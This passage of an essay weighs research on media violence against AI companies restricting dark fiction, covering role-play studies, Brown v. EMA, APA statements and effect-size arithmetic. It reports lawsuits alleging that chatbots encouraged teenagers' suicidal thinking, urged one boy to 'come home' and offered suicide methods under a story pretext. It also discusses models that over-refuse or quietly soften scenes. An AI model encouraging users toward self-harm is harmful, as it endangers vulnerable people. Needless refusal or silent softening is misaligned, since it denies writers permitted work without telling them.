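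More importantly, the study had no group who avoided violent media, so it cannot show whether such media impair emotion recognition. It also measured reactions to photographs rather than aggression, and the students had chosen their own media habits. It neither supports nor refutes the fear that interactive violence is especially harmful.

Writing with a model also differs from playing a game. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations, changing small details such as whether a scarf was magical. This looks more like editing than playing a violent game. The studies of interactivity probably apply better to a user who acts out violence in role play than to one who asks for another draft.

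### Replies fitted to one person, and stories that never end

A film-maker has to please a large audience, but a model can write the revenge story that one angry person wants. It could use the name of that person's former boss and reproduce a real argument. This might make the story more persuasive, but we can learn little about that effect from studies in which everyone plays the same game. Personalisation can also reduce exposure, because a user who dislikes gore can ask for none. No study described here compares the behavioural effects of personalised and standard violent stories.

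The unlimited length of AI-written fiction might matter if effects accumulate. But many people have already played violent games for hundreds of hours, and the best estimates of the long-term correlation with aggression are still only 0.06 to 0.08. Repetition might also bore people. A few people, though, use the models for fiction so heavily that their level of exposure may be new.

Gupta and colleagues analysed 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% included a request for fiction, broadly defined. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the conversations that included such a request. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell to 7.1%. They call some of the heaviest users "infinite story demanders" because these users keep asking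 for versions of the same story, sometimes for months.

Automated filters had labelled 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic, but this figure doesn't measure how many were violent. One flagged message was enough to label a whole conversation, and 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit. The users had also chosen a free service that required no account, so they may have been unusually interested in forbidden material.

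Such concentrated use would make harm easy to miss. Suppose violent fiction raised aggression by 0.3 standard deviations among the heaviest 2% of users and did not affect anyone else. The average effect across all users would be 0.006 standard deviations, which no ordinary study could detect. To test whether endless stories are harmful, researchers should therefore recruit heavy users. If they found harm, a limit on very long sessions would be better targeted than refusing the novelist one scene.

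### A character who talks back

In role play, the secret policeman can answer the user. This could make the story more absorbing, but it doesn't necessarily do so, and people may find it tiring to keep up their side of the conversation. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 130 players of a prototype called *Campus Culture Week*. Some typed freely and received AI-written replies, while others chose from preset options and received scripted ones. Those who typed freely felt more autonomous but reported more mental effort and less trust, and the two groups' overall experience did not differ significantly.

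Whether the user is the attacker or the victim also matters. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues studied Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to chat with, in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). They found violent themes in the descriptions of 22% of 1,468 popular characters and 12% of 1,000 characters chosen at random. Characters were violent towards the user more often than the user was violent towards them, and many of the stories resembled dark romance novels. The researchers counted a character as violent even if its description only called it "murderous", and they did not examine users' conversations with the characters.

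Other users play the attacker. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found "violence play", in which users act out fights or abuse to feel powerful, in 5.6% of the posts it examined about Character.AI. In the dialogues studied in *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), users usually started the violent or sexual talk. When such talk surged, chatbots played along in roughly 60% to 70% of their replies. Theories of rehearsal would predict more aggression among people who play attackers. For people who play victims, a more natural worry is that they come to accept abuse, which research on aggression does not address.

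The closest evidence on later behaviour comes from an experiment that did not involve fiction. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), about 150 people interacted with ChatGPT and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had skipped a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion in their emails than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38). This suggests that how people treat a chatbot can affect how they treat a person soon afterwards. But the result does not show whether blame made people harsher or praise made them kinder, and a stern email about a skipped safety check may be appropriate. Blaming ChatGPT for a real mistake is also different from threatening a fictional prisoner.

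Researchers could test premise 3 directly, without much difficulty, by randomly assigning adults to write a torture scene with a model, write an equally tense but non-violent scene with the same model, or read a finished torture scene. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of violence, and comparing the two groups given torture scenes would show whether shaping the story matters. The experiment would need about 610 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08 with a two-sided test. An online study of that size is affordable, and a company that cites harm to readers as a reason for refusing dark fiction could pay for it.

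### Companion chatbots and the lawsuits over deaths

People use companion chatbots for an ongoing relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. The concern is mainly how that relationship affects the user, and the stories involved may not be dark at all. But companion use and fiction overlap. Kieserman and colleagues found that many people used Character.AI mainly for role play and storytelling, while some posted on Reddit that they felt addicted or worried that no real partner could compare. Others wrote that it helped them practise for difficult situations. These posts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are.

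The best-known lawsuit began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleges that he became emotionally dependent on the company's chatbots, that they failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide, and that one playing a *Game of Thrones* character urged him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and continued the conversations despite clear signs of danger. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

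In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a claim, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had written something else.

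The three alleged mechanisms call for different precautions. Limits on use might reduce dependence, and a chatbot that detected distress better might stop the role play and direct the user to help. Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would ban under-18s from its platform. A ban on dark fiction would address these problems poorly, because a user can become dependent on a cheerful romance and "come home" is an ordinary line in a love story.

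### Depiction, encouragement and usable instruction

The line is dangerous in the alleged case because the chatbot addressed it to a boy who might act on it. When a character in a novel urges another character to die, the novel only depicts encouragement, because the person being urged does not exist and the reader merely observes. A chatbot that urges its user to die is encouraging a real person, even if it is speaking as a fictional queen.

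In role play, it can be hard to tell whether "you" means the character or the user. A model can usually assume it means the character while the user is clearly playing a part. If the user mentions a real plan or real despair, the model should stop speaking as the character and answer the user directly. This precaution does not depend on premise 1, because someone who thinks violent films are harmless can still object to telling a suicidal teenager to die.

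Research on media violence cannot settle how dangerous it is for an AI to encourage users to hurt themselves or others. Players of *Doom II* shot monsters, but nobody told them to hurt the person waiting to put a hand in cold water. Studies of suicide in fiction mostly concern people who watched a story about someone else. Bushman's scripture experiments are perhaps a partial exception, since some believers may have read God's command to the Israelites as guidance for themselves. That might help explain why the passage affected believers more, though the experiments did not test this.

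Studies of violent games don't measure the risk of usable instructions, which lies in the information itself. A working recipe for poison is as dangerous in a comic novel as in a manual. The risk depends on whether the information is accurate and detailed enough to use, and on how much the model adds to what people can easily find. A practical test is whether the text would still help someone cause harm if the characters and plot were removed. The parents suing OpenAI also allege that ChatGPT offered their son information about suicide methods if he wanted it for a story. If that is true, the failure was to treat a request for information as harmless because it came with a fictional purpose.

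The novelist's chapter could raise all three issues. The policeman's cruelty to the prisoner is depiction, and so is his remark that the prisoner would be better off dead. An exact account of how to kill someone without leaving evidence would be usable instruction, but the model could leave that out and still write the murder. If the novelist then writes, "I feel the same way as the prisoner, and I have decided to do it tonight," the model should not answer in the policeman's voice.

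## How courts and professional bodies weigh small effects against the costs of restriction

Premise 4 is that a restriction reduces exposure to harmful material, and premise 5 is that the gain outweighs what writers and readers lose. Laboratory experiments can't settle either premise. The fullest public argument about them was in American courts, over a video game law that never took effect.

### California's law and the evidence for it

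In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The ban covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. To be covered, a game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, violate community standards for what is suitable for them, and lack serious artistic or other value for them. Parents, aunts and uncles could still buy such games for a child.

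The games industry sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Seven of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, and five of them joined an opinion by Antonin Scalia. He wrote that games are speech, which the government may not restrict for its content outside a few traditional categories such as incitement and obscenity, and that obscenity covers only sexual material. To restrict violent speech, a state must therefore pass "strict scrutiny". It must identify an actual problem and show that a narrowly drawn restriction is necessary to solve it, and ambiguous evidence is not enough.

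California relied mainly on Craig Anderson's research. It conceded that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that legislators may make predictions from competing studies. Scalia answered that the studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and "minuscule" effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. One study found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", and Scalia did not think the state had a compelling interest in preventing this.

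His criticism is partly mistaken. He did not distinguish surveys, which show only correlations, from randomised experiments, which can show that a game caused a louder noise. The experiments had other weaknesses, such as publication bias and flexible scoring, and much of the work that exposed them appeared after 2011. But his remark about louder noises challenges premise 2, that the measured aggression is worth preventing, and would apply even if the experiments had been flawless.

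Scalia's other main objection was that the law left out too much. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that violent games and violent television have effects of about the same size. He had also acknowledged that researchers found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons, the children's game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and even a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made the justices doubt that aggression was its real concern. The same test is useful for AI companies. If a company's rules block the novelist's torture scene to prevent aggression but allow a cartoon script in which a coyote falls off a cliff, the company probably has some other reason for the restriction.

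### Where Alito and Breyer disagreed

Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because it was too vague. Children's stories are full of killing, so reasonable people will disagree about when an interest in violence becomes "deviant or morbid". The law also made no distinction between a small child and a 17-year-old. Alito left open whether a better-drafted law would survive. He worried that people who cannot tell what a law forbids will also avoid things it allows, and this applies to company rules too. A model trained to avoid "extreme" gore, without a definition of "extreme", may well soften scenes that the company meant to allow.

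Alito also thought the majority was too sure that games are like books. Scalia had pointed out that children have been choosing how the plots of adventure books unfold since at least 1969, and quoted a judge's remark that the better literature is, the more interactive it is. Alito replied that players spend hours controlling realistic killings, and can use photographs to make characters that look like real people. His caution seems even more apt for AI-written fiction, because an angry user can ask for a story in which a former boss is tortured by name. However, Alito was arguing against a hasty ruling, and uncertainty about a new medium justifies studying it more than it justifies restricting it.

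Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law. He also applied strict scrutiny, but thought the burden on speech was modest because adults could still buy anything and children needed only a willing parent. He admitted he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right. He would have deferred to the legislature because several associations of health professionals supported its view.

Deferring to experts is a sensible approach for a judge, but it depends on how well the experts have weighed the studies. Breyer cited the Dutch experiment by Polman and colleagues as evidence that playing a violent game is worse than watching one, although only eight boys in the experiment played the violent game.

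Breyer's best argument is that the Court's decisions are inconsistent. They allow a state to stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman, unless she is also topless. This is odd, though a state could remove the inconsistency by relaxing its rules on nudity instead of tightening its rules on violence.

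### Why the ruling does not bind a company

*Brown* still limits what American governments can restrict. The Congressional Research Service cites it as an example of strict scrutiny in *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain websites to check users' ages before showing sexual material, but it applied a less demanding test because the material was obscene for minors and therefore unprotected. Violent material is not in that category, so a state that required age checks for torture scenes would probably find its law much harder to defend.

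None of this applies to a company's own choices. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019) that the free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A company may lawfully refuse the novelist for reasons that a legislature could not use, including disgust, which Scalia wrote is not a valid basis for restricting expression.

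The First Amendment may also protect an AI company's choice to have its model refuse to write a violent scene. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that online platforms express themselves when they choose which views to convey. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that AI companies do the same when they select training data and shape guardrails. If so, a law requiring models to write such scenes would be as constitutionally suspect as one forbidding it.

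Barthold is writing as an advocate, though, and courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. Character.AI raised free speech as a defence when Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that the judge let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a comparison between such cases and *Brown*, and a warning that governments could dictate chatbots' political content if the output had no protection. Without that protection, a legislature could also restrict dark fiction on much weaker evidence than California had.

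A company can reasonably be held to a lower standard than a state, because a user it refuses can try another company, whereas California's fine would have applied to every shop that sold to minors. But a company that cites harm to readers should still be able to answer Scalia's questions about whether the problem is real, whether the rule would reduce it, and whether the rule covers more people than it needs to.

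### The psychologists' resolutions

Breyer relied partly on a 2005 resolution in which the American Psychological Association said that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings, and that practising violence may do more harm than watching it.

*Council takes action on diverse priorities* (Monitor on Psychology, 2015) reports that the association's task force found a consistent link between violent games and increased aggression, but insufficient evidence about criminal violence or delinquency. The task force called violent games one risk factor among many. The association's resolution counts acts such as insults, threats, hitting and pushing as aggression, according to Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real-world aggression*.

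In 2020 the association reviewed the resolution because politicians and journalists had cited it as proof that games cause mass shootings. The new version still reports a small, reliable link between violent games and "aggressive outcomes, such as yelling and pushing", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. But it opens with a warning against misuse and calls blaming violence on violent games "not scientifically sound". The gaming site Gamepur quotes the task force as saying that violence is only one form of aggression.

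Commentators have read more into the APA's 2020 statement than it contains. *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, welcomed it as a slow change of course. The tone did change, but the APA had already written in 2015 that the evidence on criminal violence was insufficient. GamesIndustry.biz reports that the APA reaffirmed that there is "no causal link" with violent behaviour. Insufficient evidence doesn't rule out a link, and *Why We Need to Return to the Question*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, rightly objects that the proper conclusion is "unclear".

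Not all of the association's members accept even the finding on milder aggression. APA Division 46's *The News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee*, a statement from its media psychologists, describes the laboratory evidence on minor aggression as "a matter of reasonable debate". A company can therefore cite the association for a small link with yelling and pushing if it mentions the dispute, but not for a link with violence.

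The resolutions are also a poor basis for a ban. In 2015 the association asked the industry to design games suited to players' ages, asked the ratings board to describe the level and type of violence more precisely, and called for more research.

### Age ratings

The American games industry already had a voluntary age rating system when the Supreme Court heard *Brown*. The Entertainment Software Rating Board labelled games from "Early Childhood" to "Adults Only", with "Mature" for players aged 17 and over. The retailers' association encouraged shops to sell Mature games to minors only if a parent consented.

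Shops' voluntary enforcement of game ratings worked badly at first. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission found that 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 could buy a Mature game. By 2009 the figure was about 20%, although it was nearly 50% at one large chain. Scalia thought the remaining gap was too small to justify a law, and noted that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to minors despite the ban. Alito replied that the industry had adopted ratings under threat of federal regulation, and might relax once the threat had gone. The figures show that shops can improve a great deal without a legal ban, but not that they would have improved without the threat of one.

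The figures also measure store sales, which are only part of premise 4, because a boy who can't buy a game may still play it at a friend's house.

For adults, ratings cost much less than refusals do:

| Measure | The adult novelist | A 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the content beforehand | Gets the scene | Gets the scene |
| Age limit that a parent can lift | Gets the scene, perhaps after proving their age | Gets it if a parent agrees |
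| Age limit without exceptions | Gets the scene, perhaps after proving their age | Does not get it |
| Refusal for everyone | Does not get the scene | Does not get it |

An AI company can't copy the game ratings system exactly, because a ratings board examines a finished game, while a model writes each story on request. But the company could label settings instead of stories. An adult could choose whether to allow graphic violence, and the model could warn users before a brutal scene. The main difficulty is knowing who is an adult, because the company can't see its customers as a shop assistant can.

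### The arithmetic of a small effect

How much a small average effect matters at the extremes depends on the numbers. Suppose again that aggression follows a bell curve, and that 2.5% of people are above some worrying level. That level is 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If exposure to dark fiction raises everyone's aggression by *s* standard deviations, the share of people above the level becomes:

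1 − Φ(1.96 − *s*)

Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. Reasonable values to try for *s* are 0.06, roughly the pooled long-term estimate for violent games in Drummond and colleagues' meta-analysis, and 0.012, the average in its ten best studies.

The calculation also has to allow for substitution, where people who can't get the material from one source get it from another. Nobody knows how often refused users do this, but torture scenes are easy to find in bookshops, on streaming services and from other models. If nine in ten refused users find something similar, the rule removes only a tenth of the effect.

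| Rise in aggression | Share above the level | Extra people per million | Number the rule prevents | Users refused for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50% | 0 | – | – |
| 0.012 | 2.57% | about 710 | about 71 | about 14,000 |
| 0.06 | 2.87% | about 3,700 | about 370 | about 2,700 |

An extra 3,700 people per million is the strongest figure available to someone who wants to restrict dark fiction. But it depends on the assumptions that the fiction causes the whole difference, that aggression follows a bell curve on which everyone shifts equally, and that high scores on the aggression scale indicate violence. Each assumption strengthens the case for restriction, and the studies give reasons to doubt all three. For example, if the people above the level only insult and shove others unusually often, the rule would prevent some insults and shoves rather than assaults.

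The people who cross the threshold also change no more than anyone else. If the aggression scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations moves each person by 0.6 points. Someone who scored 0.3 points below the threshold now scores 0.3 points above it, and their colleagues would be unlikely to notice the difference.

The figures are also too high for any realistic rule, because an estimate of 0.06 describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure. Adults get most of their fictional violence from films, games, television and books, so a model's refusals change their total exposure very little. If a rule would lower exposure by a hundredth of a standard deviation when no one turned to other sources, it would keep about 35 people per million from crossing the level. If nine in ten people turned to other sources, it would keep three or four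 per million from crossing it.

Substitution can also make matters worse, because a user turned away by a careful company may go to a model that will write anything and is worse at detecting threats or despair. Violent films seem to have reduced assaults partly by keeping young men out of bars, so what people would otherwise be doing can matter more than what they watch. This argument is weaker for usable instructions, because a working recipe for a poison may be much harder to find elsewhere than a murder scene.

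### What writers and readers lose

Premise 5 also requires someone to count the burdens of restriction, which are harder to express in numbers. If a model refuses to write the torture scene, the novelist can write it unaided or change models halfway through the draft. That is a nuisance for a skilled writer, but a greater loss for someone who depends on the model more, such as a writer with a disability or one working in a second language.

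The subjects at risk matter more than the hours. Someone who grew up with a violent father may want to write about that childhood, and the story may be worthless without the violence. The same is true of a refugee writing about a massacre or a veteran writing about an interrogation. A rule against cruelty cannot easily separate these writers from people who simply enjoy cruelty, since their scenes may contain the same acts. If the model softens the father into a man who shouts occasionally, the story loses its point, and the writer may not be told about the change.

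Refusals are also likely to be uneven. If an exception for art depends on context, a professional who explains the plot, theme and literary purpose will probably get the scene, while a 19-year-old who types "write a torture scene" will get a milder one, even though both may be equally serious. Such a rule favors people who know which explanations get a request accepted, and an ill-intentioned user can learn those as easily as a novelist can.

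The losses from restricting dark fiction may be small at the moment, since leading models almost never refuse to discuss well-known books. But refusal counts don't include softened responses, and softening may be more common than refusal when a model writes a new scene.

A consistent rule against graphic violence would cover a lot of respected literature. In *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed violent stories that Americans give to children. Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven, Odysseus grinds out the eye of the Cyclops with a heated stake, and schoolboys murder Piggy in *Lord of the Flies*. If these scenes have literary value, living writers should be able to attempt similar ones, even if most of the results have less merit.

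### Whether dark fiction does people good

Some researchers think that frightening stories let people rehearse fear safely. In *Pandemic Practice* (2021), Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fans of horror films reported greater psychological resilience than non-fans. Fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse also reported being better prepared.

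The evidence that zombie films build resilience is a correlation from one survey, based on people's own reports. Calm people may enjoy horror more, in which case the films did not make them resilient. Critics reject this kind of evidence when it is used to show that violent games cause harm, so they should be equally doubtful when it is used to show that zombie films have a benefit.

Randomised studies of writing about painful experiences provide stronger evidence of cause than the surveys of horror fans or gamers. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis, *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, pooled 146 such studies, in which people disclosed personal thoughts and feelings, usually in writing. It found an average benefit to health and well-being equivalent to a correlation of 0.075. This is only indirectly relevant to dark fiction, because the participants wrote about their own lives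 and had no AI model to help them. A survivor who turns their abuse into a novel is doing something similar, but a thriller writer may not be.

The benefit of writing about painful experiences is almost the same size as the best long-term estimates of the harm from violent games, which are 0.06 to 0.08. If an effect of that size is large enough to justify restricting what people read, a company should also worry about refusing people who want to write about the worst things that have happened to them. Dismissing the harm as too small to matter would mean dismissing the benefit as well.

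### The case for caution

VanderWeele makes the most careful case that small effects can add up across millions of people. He also thinks that violent games played often enough may gradually affect a person's character. His clearest example of small effects adding up is an estimate that the series *13 Reasons Why* led to 103 adolescent suicides. Other researchers dispute whether the series caused any, but he is right in principle, because a statistically small effect would be no defence if a programme did cause 103 deaths.

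With the same restriction, a company with 100 million users would prevent a hundred times as many harms as a company with one million, but it would also refuse a hundred times as many harmless requests, so the number of users refused for each harm prevented stays the same. A large company does have a stronger duty to study how its models affect people, because a single mistaken rule affects all its users at once, and it can better afford the research.

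VanderWeele does not think his findings justify "extreme censorship" or restrictions on freedom of speech. He wants researchers to present the evidence clearly and producers to consider it when they decide what to make. He also reports that portrayals of suicide increased suicides in about two-thirds of settings, but may have had moderate protective effects in about one in five. This suggests one reason for restraint, because a ban on the subject would remove helpful stories along with harmful ones, whereas advice about how to handle it might preserve the helpful ones.

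The case for caution is stronger for children. Jay Hull, who worked on the Prescott meta-analysis, told Scientific American about an earlier study of pupils who had not been sent to the principal's office in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 9% of those who often played violent games were sent there for fighting, compared with 4.8% of those who rarely played. Most parents would want to prevent fights at school, so premise 2 is easy to accept here.

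But chance or other differences between the children probably explain some of the near-doubling. On a bell curve, 4.8% and 9% correspond to a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. The study's estimated effect was 0.083, so for the games to explain the whole gap, the two groups would have to differ by almost four standard deviations in how much they played.

Children also have less experience to judge a story against, and the 2015 task force found very few studies of children under ten. It is reasonable for a company to be careful where there is little evidence and restriction does little harm, though the harm is not always small. A 15-year-old loses little if the model tones down a gory fight scene she wants, but she loses a good deal if she is trying to write about a war she fled.

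A company could deal with many of these cases by starting teenagers on the milder setting and letting their parents change it. This would also avoid Scalia's objection to California's law, which was that it imposed the state's view of what parents ought to want because it covered children whose parents had no objection. Parental control would not help a girl whose story is about her parents, so the model should still write about violence at home without graphic detail, and tell her where to get help if the story turns out to be true.
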